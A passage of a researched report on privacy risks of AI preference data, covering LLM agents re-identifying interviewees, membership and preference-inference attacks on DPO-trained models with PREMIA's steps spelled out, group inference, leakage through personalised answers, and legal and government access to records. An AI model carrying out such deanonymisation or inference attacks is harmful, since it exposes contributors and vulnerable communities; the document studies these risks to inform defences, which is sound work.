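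Li told Anthropic about the findings the day after the release, and suggested taking the dataset down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Li points out that the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. In its reply, Anthropic maintained that it had permission to publish the interviews, but didn't dispute that outsiders can identify some participants.

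Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used a different agent to identify people in the same dataset. They selected 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine correct and two wrong, though they acknowledge that they could not fully verify the nine.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. After they removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers say these users were probably easier to identify than most, since people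 who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. The test also drew on everything a user had posted on the site, which is often far more than a contributor writes in one study.

People are much easier to identify when a dataset contains more of their text. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film forum and those from specialist forums, then tried to match each user's two halves from their opinions of films. When 90% of the matches they made were correct, they found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A contributor who answers one short survey is therefore much harder to identify than one who takes part in many studies under the same code.

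Later studies covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) traced 53 of them to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a stricter count, running the search up to four times for each promising interview and keeping a match only if the same name came up at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The rate was higher among scientists than among the other groups. Agreement between runs makes a match more likely to be right but doesn't prove it, because a model can repeat a mistake.

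The 3.4% rate means that this search did not identify most of these interviewees, but a later search could identify more. This one relied mainly on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and some scientists had not yet published their projects when they were interviewed. A publisher cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a dataset that is safe today also has to withstand the models and public records that will exist in ten years.

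### How much redaction helps

Free text is usually protected with software that masks names, places, dates and organisations. Li and colleagues ran a widely used tool of this kind, Microsoft's Presidio, on the 53 interviews they had traced. Between 26 and 40 remained identifiable, depending on the AI model used for the search.

Wen and Li found a similar weakness in a test where they knew the right answers. They had an AI model write 822 imaginary interviews based on real people who had publicly answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The best agents identified nearly half of these people. When Wen and Li masked names and similar details in 143 of the interviews that at least one agent had solved, at least one agent still identified the person in 85% of them. The masking changed only 0.42% of the text and left in ordinary phrases that together identify someone, such as a job, a project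 and the years spent on it.

More thorough editing works better. When Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones, the agents' average success rate fell from 75% to 34%. Li and colleagues built a system that looks for risky passages in each interview and rewrites only those. Its strongest versions left zero to seven of the 53 interviews identifiable and kept about three-quarters of the information a researcher might want.

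The lost quarter could matter more in preference data from a small community. A developer who wants to know how Amina's faith shapes her view of medical advice needs a record that mentions her faith. If the editor changes "my mosque" to "a local organisation", she is harder to find, but the developer also learns less about why she preferred one answer to another.

### Do these findings apply to vulnerable groups?

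Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names that search engines index. Many people in marginalized communities have no comparable record, so an agent that can match a chemist to a thesis may find nothing about a cleaner who has just arrived in the country.

Whether someone can be identified depends on whether a public source contains the same distinctive details as the dataset, not on fame alone. In Wen and Li's test, the agents confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. According to the researchers, this is because a professor's institution and research topic together identify one person, while many actors share the same film credits. Public sources contain matching details about some vulnerable people, such as an activist who gives interviews or the founder of a small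 charity.

AI agents can sometimes identify private individuals. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 without users' names. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence, such as business registers and the websites of local institutions. The researchers had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so ten in 40 is not a reliable estimate for the average user. They also gave the agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, and it correctly named one person. Most of the other conversations gave it only a vague idea of who the person might be.

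A thin public record brings a different danger, which is that the search names the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of an attacker's guesses that are right:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people in the dataset who have a public profile. Of those people, T is the share the attacker names correctly, and M is the share the attacker mistakes for someone else. F is the share of people without a public profile to whom the attacker still assigns a name.

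Suppose an attacker tries to match each person's records to a profile. When the person has a profile, the attacker names the right person 50% of the time, the wrong person 5% of the time, and otherwise no one. When the person has no profile, the attacker still names someone 5% of the time. If everyone in the dataset has a profile, 91% of the attacker's guesses are right. If only one person in ten has a profile, the same method gives guesses that are right 50% of the time, and the other half name people who had nothing to do with the records. A police force that acted on such a list could arrest someone over opinions that a stranger wrote.

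An attacker can avoid most of these errors by ignoring weak matches. Wen and Li found that the models' own confidence ratings were a good guide to which matches to trust. For six of the agents, at least 89% of the names marked as high-confidence were correct. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could identify about 9% of the accounts that had one while keeping 90% of guesses correct. The average risk can therefore be low even when the risk is high for the few members of a community who are visible online.

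These studies all tested whether strangers with computers could identify people. None was designed to measure the risk to marginalized groups, or to test whether people who know a contributor could recognise her. In a small community, recognition by an acquaintance may well be the greater risk. Each yes-or-no detail that applies to half of a population halves the number of people it could describe. Singling out one person among Britain's nearly 70 million takes about 26 such details, since 2²⁶ is roughly 67 million. In a community of 600, it takes about nine or ten. A rare detail narrows the search as much as several common ones, and a neighbour already knows most of these details.

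Neighbours may also know who took part, especially if a local organisation recruited the contributors. Suppose a woman writes that she left her husband after her second child and now interprets for other refugees at the clinic. A search engine may not identify her from that sentence, but her cousin would, even if the publisher had masked the name of the town.

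## What a trained model reveals about contributors and their groups

Even if a developer keeps its preference records secret, releasing the trained model may still reveal information about the contributors. Training on the records changes how the model answers, and outsiders can study those changes. They may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, or work out what the contributors as a group tend to prefer.

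### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means working out from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models usually fit their training examples more closely than similar examples they weren't trained on. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) designed PREMIA, a version for preference records.

The attacker starts with a complete record: the prompt, the answer the contributor chose and the one they rejected. The attacker also needs the released model and a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. The attack then takes four steps.

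1. Find how likely each model is to write the chosen answer, and divide the released model's figure by the reference model's.
2. Do the same for the rejected answer.
3. Subtract the second ratio from the first to get a score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, conclude that the record was in the training data.

Suppose that, for a record in the training data, the released model is three times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. For a record the model was not trained on, the ratios might be 1.2 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.3. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would classify both records correctly. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more training records. The attacker needs the reference model because some answers, such as short and conventional ones, are likely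 under any model.

Feng and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets. One pairs answers to programming questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more votes as the chosen one. The other pairs texts based on IMDB film reviews and treats the positive one as chosen. They trained each model both with a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler and widely used method that trains the main model directly on the comparisons.

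The table gives the attack's AUROC, which is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random new one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
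| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The attack barely beat guessing on models trained with PPO. On models trained with DPO, it worked very well for Stack Exchange but poorly for IMDB, especially with larger models. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the IMDB task. After training on a fifth of the data, Mistral could distinguish the chosen texts from the rejected ones more than 90% of the time, so memorising individual pairs would have helped little. Choices about religion or policing are probably closer to the harder Stack Exchange task, because no simple rule predicts them.

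### Why direct preference optimization leaks more

DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model does, but it calculates each answer's score from the main model's own probabilities:

r = β × log(p_trained / p_reference)

Here p_trained and p_reference are the probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model assign to the answer, and β is a constant that controls how far training moves the model. Training widens the gap between r for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one. PREMIA's score compares the ratio of p_trained to p_reference for the same two answers, so DPO directly increases what the attacker measures.

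With PPO, developers use the records to train only the reward model, so the records influence the main model only indirectly, through the scores its answers receive. PPO was better for privacy and not obviously worse for quality. On Stack Exchange, the reward model scored Mistral's answers slightly higher after PPO than after DPO, although that comparison favours PPO, which trains a model to earn high scores. Feng and colleagues attacked only the main model, but a developer that also released its reward model would be publishing a model trained directly on the records.

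Another team repeated the attack on models trained with DPO on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human preferences. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.74 for Qwen-3-4B, 0.70 for Llama-3-8B and 0.65 for Gemma-2-2B without privacy protection. These results confirm that the leak isn't limited to Stack Exchange, but they are well below 0.93.

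### What the attacker must already know

PREMIA's results are close to a worst case. The attacker must have the exact prompt and both answers, know which one the contributor chose, and obtain precise probabilities from both the trained model and a reference model. These probabilities are easy to get for models that anyone can download. The reference model doesn't have to be the one the trained model started from. When Feng and colleagues attacked Open-LLaMA 3B with the 7B version as the reference, the AUROC was still 0.86. They acknowledge that attacking closed models, whose earlier versions are not available, would require a different method.

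An attacker who holds a complete record also has little left to learn from it. Confirming that the record was in the training data matters mainly if taking part reveals something about the person, for example because the developer recruited only people living with HIV. Even then, the attacker needs another way to link the record to a person, since it may contain no name and a machine may have written both answers.

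An attacker would learn more from an attack that reveals the contributor's choice. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, assumed that the attacker knows the prompt and both answers but not which one the contributor preferred. The attacker guesses that it is the answer whose probability training raised more. Some of these guesses will be right because the model has learned what people generally like, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted that effect. Suppose training raises the attacker's accuracy from 55% to 75% on pairs in the training data, and from 55% to 67% on new pairs. The gains are 20 and 12 percentage points, and the 8-point difference reflects memorization of particular choices.

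With standard DPO, the difference was 9.8 points for conversations that Anthropic collected and 7.4 points for summaries that people compared for OpenAI. Differences of this size are evidence of memorisation, but each individual guess is still unreliable. Jiang and colleagues used a simple attack, and a stronger one might do better.

### When the attacker has other writing by the contributor

An attacker who lacks the texts a person contributed can sometimes use other texts by that person to infer whether their writing was used in training. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on texts from some people and not others. They checked whether the trained model assigned higher probability to a person's new texts than a reference model did. The AUROC for identifying people whose texts were used in training was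 0.88 for emails from the company Enron, 0.66 for news articles (treating each website as a person) and 0.56 for Reddit comments.

People were easier to detect if they had supplied a large share of the data or wrote unlike everyone else. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same phrase of about ten words or word fragments into all of a Reddit user's comments, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. A member of a small community who uses its distinctive expressions could stand out in the same way. Contributing less reduces the risk of detection. In a test with news articles, the attack's AUROC fell from 0.77 to almost chance when each source supplied five documents instead of 100.

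This research concerns text that a model learns to write. A contributor who only chooses between two machine-written answers leaves no writing style to detect. The risk is greater if the developer also trains the model on the contributor's own prompts or example answers, because models can repeat such text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave the open model OLMo 2 only the markers that come before a user's message. The model then wrote questions and answers, some nearly identical to its training examples. They studied data used for supervised training and reinforcement learning, not preference pairs, and could recognise the copies because OLMo 2's training data is public. An outsider with only the model's output would have trouble telling a real person's words from invented ones.

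### Learning about a whole group

A landlord who screens out members of a minority relies on group inference, which means using data from some members of a group to learn about the whole group, including people who gave no data.

The simplest attack on a trained model estimates what share of the people in its training data have a particular trait. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained models on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to estimate what share of the patients were women or had a certain type of illness. In one attack, they gave the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and had it write many conversations. They labelled each one and counted how many featured a woman, for example. This worked especially well when the model had learned to write the patient's part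 as well as the doctor's. The attacker needed no access to the model's internal workings and learned nothing about any particular patient.

A developer can try to disguise what share of the training data has a given property. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to push the share of a model's outputs with that property towards a target. This suits a medical chatbot, which doesn't need to reveal how many of its training patients were women, but it conflicts with distributional pluralism, which aims to reproduce the proportions of a population's views.

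Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, demonstrated group inference on people's values. They used the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, democracy and gender equality in more than 120 societies. They trained a language model on each region's average answers, so the model never saw any individual's answers. Their attacker could inspect the released model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) but not the survey data. The attacker used the model to reconstruct each region's typical answers, then tried to tell which region a given record came from.

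Qi and colleagues report a high probability of success, but their paper is mostly about defences and describes the attack only briefly. It shows the result as a curve without an accuracy figure, so it is hard to judge how strong the attack was. They note that the attack works on groups and doesn't identify individuals. A person's region is rarely a secret, but the same approach could in principle be used with any trait a developer uses to group contributors, including faith or sexuality.

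### From 200 volunteers to a stranger

Some datasets already link ratings to sensitive traits. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) uses five datasets that record annotators' characteristics alongside their labels. One, about toxic comments, includes each annotator's LGBTQ status, political affiliation, race and how important religion is to them. Anyone with such data can train a program, called a classifier, to estimate which group a person belongs to.

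In an invented example, a religious community makes up 2% of a city, and a developer collects preferences from 200 volunteers in the community and 200 other residents. The last column is the community's percentage divided by the other residents' percentage.

| Preferred answer | Community volunteers | Other residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice that suggests consulting the family | 140 (70%) | 60 (30%) | 2.33 |
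| A reply with a formal greeting | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) | 2 |
| A recipe without alcohol | 180 (90%) | 60 (30%) | 3 |

Sara lives in the city and has never contributed to an AI dataset, but a shopping app has logged her making all three choices. Before using them, the classifier gives her a 2% chance of belonging to the community, which is odds of 2 to 98. It then multiplies the odds by the three ratios:

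(2 / 98) × 2.33 × 2 × 3 ≈ 0.286

Odds of 0.286 correspond to a probability of 0.286 / 1.286, or 22%. If Sara lived in a neighbourhood where 20% of people belonged to the community, the same choices would raise the probability to 78%.

The classifier can also estimate what Sara believes. Suppose 75% of the volunteers and 30% of the other residents distrust the police. The estimated probability that Sara distrusts them is then 0.22 × 75% + 0.78 × 30%, or about 40%. In the neighbourhood with more members, it is 65%. If one volunteer withdrew her records, these figures would hardly change, because the 70% in the first row would become 69.8% or 70.4%, depending on which option she had chosen.

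The calculation assumes that the three choices are unrelated within each group and that the volunteers are typical of their community. Even if both assumptions hold, in a city of 50,000 people about 378 of the 1,000 members would make all three choices, but so would about 1,323 of the other 49,000 residents. An official who used the classifier to identify members would be wrong about nearly four in five of the people it flagged.

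Real ratings often reveal less than these. For instance, the gap that Ali and colleagues found between Black and White participants' ratings of emotional awareness would give a ratio of only about 1.18 if half of White participants called a reply emotionally aware. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also found that demographic details had little influence on predictions of how an individual would judge a text. If people's backgrounds and ratings are only weakly related, a few ratings reveal little about someone's background. A classifier would need many ratings, or questions on which the groups differ sharply, and developers who want to represent a community have good reason to ask such questions.

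### Inferring politics from ordinary conversation

General-purpose language models can already make some of these inferences without any preference data from the group. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, could tell Republicans from Democrats without special training for the task. The test used arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users whom the researchers labelled by their activity in partisan forums.

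The researchers measured success with an F1 score, which penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. Random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect guessing 1. GPT-4o scored only about 0.6 when guessing from a single Reddit text on a non-political subject. When the researchers combined its guesses for each user and kept only those in which it reported the most confidence, the score rose to 0.80. The same method scored 0.69 on Debate.org. Texts about religion, economics, science and health revealed more about users' politics than texts about sport, music or fashion. Some revealing words had no obvious political meaning, such as "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music.

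Lee and colleagues studied only English-speaking users in an American context who were unusually open about their politics, so the method may do worse with people who say less. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. The study suggests that prompts and comments in a preference dataset could reveal a contributor's politics even if the developer never asked about them. But someone who wants to infer the politics of talkative American internet users gains little from preference records, because those users' public posts are enough.

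### Group privacy and ordinary statistics

Sara never told anyone her religion and nobody found her in a dataset, so a rule that protects only contributors' records would not help her. In a 2017 essay, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that a group can have a right to privacy, because data analysis often treats people as members of a type and not as individuals. Linnet Taylor, who studies data and global development, has raised similar concerns about mobile-phone records from poorer countries. Even without names, such records can show where a group lives or moves, which is dangerous if someone wants to attack its members.

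Inferring people's traits from data about their group is not always harmful. Ordinary social statistics allow it too. An opinion poll lets anyone guess a stranger's views from her age and district, and few people would say that the pollster wronged everyone who didn't answer. A ban on learning about groups would also prevent useful research, such as studies showing that a minority receives worse medical care. The harm comes from what someone does with the inference, such as rejecting a rental application because of the applicant's probable faith.

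A published table of poll results covers only the questions the pollster asked, but anyone with a released model can try new ones and apply the answers to thousands of people with little effort. Statistical agencies often withhold figures for very small groups, while a developer who wants to include such groups seeks out their data. Huang and colleagues argue that a model can often do its job without revealing the sensitive fact, such as the share of patients who have a particular disease. That defence isn't available when a developer trains a model to reflect a community's values, because the model is supposed to express those values.

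The added risk depends on what outsiders could already find out. It is probably small for large political groups that argue in public every day. It could be much greater for a community that seldom writes online, because its preference records might be the best available guide to its members' views. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured that difference.

### Leakage through personalised answers

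A model can also expose people while they use it. A teenager who shares a tablet with his parents might ask for film suggestions and get a list of gay romances because the assistant has inferred his sexuality from earlier chats. His parents could draw the same conclusion from seeing the screen, without access to the model or its training data.

*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Inferential leakage occurs when a system infers something sensitive that it doesn't need for its task. Behavioural leakage occurs when the system's answers or recommendations reveal that information to other people. The paper also warns that outputs that look harmless separately can reveal a secret together, as when a calendar entry, an old conversation and a later recommendation might show that someone is having medical treatment. It supports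 its argument with examples rather than an experiment, and accepts that inferring what users want is often the whole point of personalisation.

Experiments support parts of the argument. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked a chatbot to infer participants' political views from their conversations with it, and the participants rated its accuracy. The chatbot inferred a "practical, centrist mindset" from one person's attention to health details and accurate data. In another case, it declined to guess because the person hadn't mentioned politics.

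A model's guesses about a user can affect its answers without appearing in them. *DAIQ* (2025) examined questions that GPT-4.1 had guessed came from a man. The model's ordinary answers to these questions were closer to the ones it gave when told the user was male than to the ones it gave when told the user was female. Users may never learn that a system has stored such a guess, or get the chance to correct it.

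Steering a model towards a group's preferences could make the group easier to recognise. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested models steered towards different demographic groups on social posts that didn't state anyone's group. The clearest differences were between models steered towards different political groups, although human annotators could infer political orientation from only one of the 120 posts. An onlooker who knew how these models tended to answer might learn something about the user from an answer that the question didn't reveal. The inference can also be wrong, and a teenager whose parents mistakenly conclude that he is gay could face the same reaction from them as one who is.

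## Who else can obtain the data

Someone who can get the original preference records doesn't need to identify contributors in a public file or study a trained model. Others can obtain the records through a lawsuit, a government demand, a sale, a theft or open publication. The company that collected the records can also use them for a purpose other than the one people gave them for, which is called secondary use.

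### Lawsuits

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge settles disputes about what to hand over. The people whose words are in the records usually have no part in the decision.

*The New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased, including those users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company usually erases deleted chats within 30 days. The order did not affect business customers whose conversations OpenAI never stored. It stopped applying to new conversations on 26 September 2025, but a month later OpenAI was still holding some from April to September because the *Times* wanted them kept.

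A magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). The publishers had asked for 120 million. OpenAI had offered the 20 million, then proposed to search them itself and provide only those involving the publishers' work. The magistrate judge relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting how the publishers could use the material. The district judge added that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, and found no rule requiring the court to choose the least intrusive method.

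Removing names often fails to make text anonymous, so a *Times* spokesperson overstated the case in telling Fox News that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk" (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). But the danger to users from this order is probably small, because the publishers' lawyers want evidence about news articles and have little reason to find out who any user is.

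In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, in November, the judge had still not ruled on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

Preference records could become evidence in the same way. A family that sued over a chatbot's dangerous advice might request records of which answers the developer's contributors had preferred. The contributors would learn of the request only if the developer told them or the press reported it. A developer can limit what a court can order it to hand over by keeping less data. But once it expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant records, even if it promised contributors that it would delete them.

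Some American research has stronger protection. The National Institutes of Health and some other agencies issue Certificates of Confidentiality, which bar researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. A study of how people with HIV judge medical chatbots might qualify for one, but an ordinary commercial ratings project probably wouldn't, because the certificates are for health-related research.

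### Government demands

American investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read private messages held by an email provider. For many other business records, an agency can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. The company's lawyers are then often the first to decide whether to comply or object in court. Contributors may never learn of a demand, because some come with an order not to tell them. In a country without independent courts, the company may have no realistic way to refuse.

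A promise of confidentiality also holds only while the law behind it is in force. Americans answered the 1940 census under a law that kept their individual answers secret. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau gave the army tables showing how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each small area, in some cities down to the block. The army used them to plan the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and the government eventually confined about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens. The tables contained no names, and the confidentiality law did not forbid sharing them.

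In March 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of individual census answers for the rest of the war. In 2000, the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson documented the Census Bureau's help to the army. In 2007, they reported that the bureau had also given the Secret Service details of 79 named people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943.

A legislature could remove the protection for preference data just as quickly, but the data would be less useful for locating a community. The census was compulsory and covered nearly everyone, so its tables showed where a whole community lived. A few hundred volunteers' ratings would not show this, although a recruiter's register of workers by faith or ethnicity would come closer.

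### Health records and immigration enforcement

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Until 2025, the government's policy was not to use Medicaid records for immigration enforcement. In June 2025, health officials ordered a transfer of enrollees' data, and on 9 July the agency that runs Medicaid signed an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to the Economic Policy Institute. A group of states sued.

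In December, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed part of the data sharing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rests on an immigration statute that requires any federal agency to provide, on request, the information it holds on the identity and location of non-citizens. The main health privacy rules did not prevent the sharing because they have exceptions for law enforcement. ICE had argued that unlawfully present immigrants' interest in relying on the old policy deserved "little to no weight", and the judge found ICE's reasoning sufficient under a lenient legal standard.

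For the 22 states in the case, the judge allowed the agency to share only the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. The agency could not share those details if it could not separate them from health records or other people's data. That condition may be hard to meet. The health research group KFF, quoted by Fortune (2026), warned that if the agency's data resembled the data available to researchers, nobody could pick out the immigrants who lacked lawful status.

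Within days, the Medicaid agency broke the limits. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes a file the agency sent to ICE on 7 January 2026 that covered millions of people, including some in the country legally. ICE passed the file to Palantir, a data analytics company whose ELITE app shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. The judge paused the sharing in late May, and ICE was supposed to delete the file. The Medicaid agency then sent it again by mistake. ICE deleted the new copy, searched more widely and found that about six of its staff still had the original. An ICE official told the court that ICE had not used the re-sent file for law enforcement, but could not promise that it had found every version. Palantir later told NPR that it had purged the data.

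On 3 September 2026, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, as Becker's reports in *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to work out how to protect others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. That month a New York judge refused to block a separate plan to share aid recipients' information with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, and other agencies. According to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, the non-profits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm. People who want to stop a transfer may therefore have to show, before any data is shared, that sharing it would cause such harm.

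### Tax records

Tax records have much stronger legal protection. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions, as Raymond (2026) explains in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. An agency investigating a crime can request a person's details, but it must supply their name and address, and only staff working directly on the investigation may receive the details.

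In 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the latest addresses of about 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS processed the request in bulk. For most of the matches, the IRS compared the name and taxpayer number with its own records but did not check the address ICE had supplied. It accepted any address field that contained a five- or nine-digit number, even beside the words "Unknown Address". The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, all to one ICE employee.

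Courts have since reached different conclusions about different parts of the arrangement:

- In November 2025, a district court in Washington barred the IRS from sharing more addresses except in strict compliance with the law. *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025) found that the agency had abandoned a policy of strict confidentiality without a proper explanation.
- On 5 February 2026, a Massachusetts court barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. It found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal cases apart from civil deportation work, as Thomson Reuters reports. The government's appeal was still pending in mid-September.
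- On 24 February, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement between the agencies. The judges held that the law does let the IRS disclose an address in response to a valid request.
- On 8 September, the same appeals court upheld the November order, because the bulk procedure ignored the conditions for a valid request.

The IRS can still share addresses with immigration authorities, but there are limits on how it does so. In the September ruling, the judges wrote that unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy" (quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*). Most of the people affected probably learned of the transfer only when it became public, and it was over before the court acted.

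Only part of this applies to preference data. The immigration statute in the Medicaid case covers records that federal agencies hold, so it would not by itself compel a private developer to hand over ratings. It could apply to a federal agency that collected feedback on a benefits chatbot and kept contributors' names and addresses. A private company would more likely receive a subpoena. But no law protects preference data as strictly as tax records are protected, and 47,289 addresses from tax records were still disclosed. Contributors would also have fewer grounds for a lawsuit.

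### Sharing and sale

A collector may also choose to share the data. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company can often share or sell records if its privacy policy permits it, though some states let residents opt out of sales. European law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data, and the company must usually tell people who will receive it, at least by category. Under either system, the company's managers decide whether to share the data, and contributors may have to search a long policy for the relevant line.

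Data can pass through an organisation that people trust to one they fear. In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported on Rohingya refugees who had fled to Bangladesh from mass killings by Myanmar's army. The UN refugee agency and Bangladesh registered them for identity cards that gave access to aid. Bangladesh then sent Myanmar the details of at least 830,000 people, including photographs and thumbprints, so that Myanmar could assess who might return.

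Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees, and nearly all said that staff had told them only about aid. Their receipts had a box recording consent to share data with Myanmar, but the receipts were in English, which most could not read. The refugee agency said it had explained the purpose, asked for consent and offered aid to people who refused. Twenty-four interviews cannot establish how many of the 830,000 people knowingly agreed. However careful it was, the agency could not control the data once two governments had it.

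A community organisation that recruits contributors could be in a similar position. Members may answer openly because they trust the organisation, while the developer and its partners get the records. Contributors usually have much less at stake, since they can normally refuse to take part in an AI project without losing food or shelter.

Governments can also obtain data through commercial sales. Joseph Cox reported in *Motherboard* in 2020 that Muslim Pro, a prayer app, had shared users' locations with a data broker whose customers included US military contractors. Few people using the app for prayer times could have guessed where their data could end up. The app's makers said they would end the arrangement.

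A collector that goes out of business may also sell its data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers' data was among its most valuable assets. A non-profit led by one of 23andMe's founders bought most of the company for $305 million. A court approved the sale, and the buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policy. A failed labelling company might sell its contributors' records with much less publicity.

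Two lawsuits accuse OpenAI of sharing chatbot data in ways users did not expect. One, filed in May 2026, alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes the other, in which two users allege that workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. The practice alleged in the second lawsuit resembles ordinary preference collection, in which a company hires people to judge real answers. This exposes information about users to the reviewers, as well as information about the reviewers to the company.

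When a developer publishes its dataset, anyone can obtain it. The developer rarely knows who has downloaded a copy, and a hostile government is unlikely to obey terms of use that forbid identifying contributors.

### Theft and accidental exposure

Thieves could also obtain the data, and the collector may not notice for months. European law requires companies to report most personal data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Every US state also has a breach law, but these laws mostly cover details such as bank accounts, identity numbers and medical records, so a company that lost only a list of codes and opinions might not have to tell anyone.

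In 2023, hackers got into about 14,000 23andMe accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites. A feature that connects relatives then let them collect information on 6.9 million people. They used the ancestry results 23andMe had provided as a service to its customers to advertise lists of those with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry. Anyone who obtained AI preference data that recorded religion or ethnicity could easily sort people in the same way.

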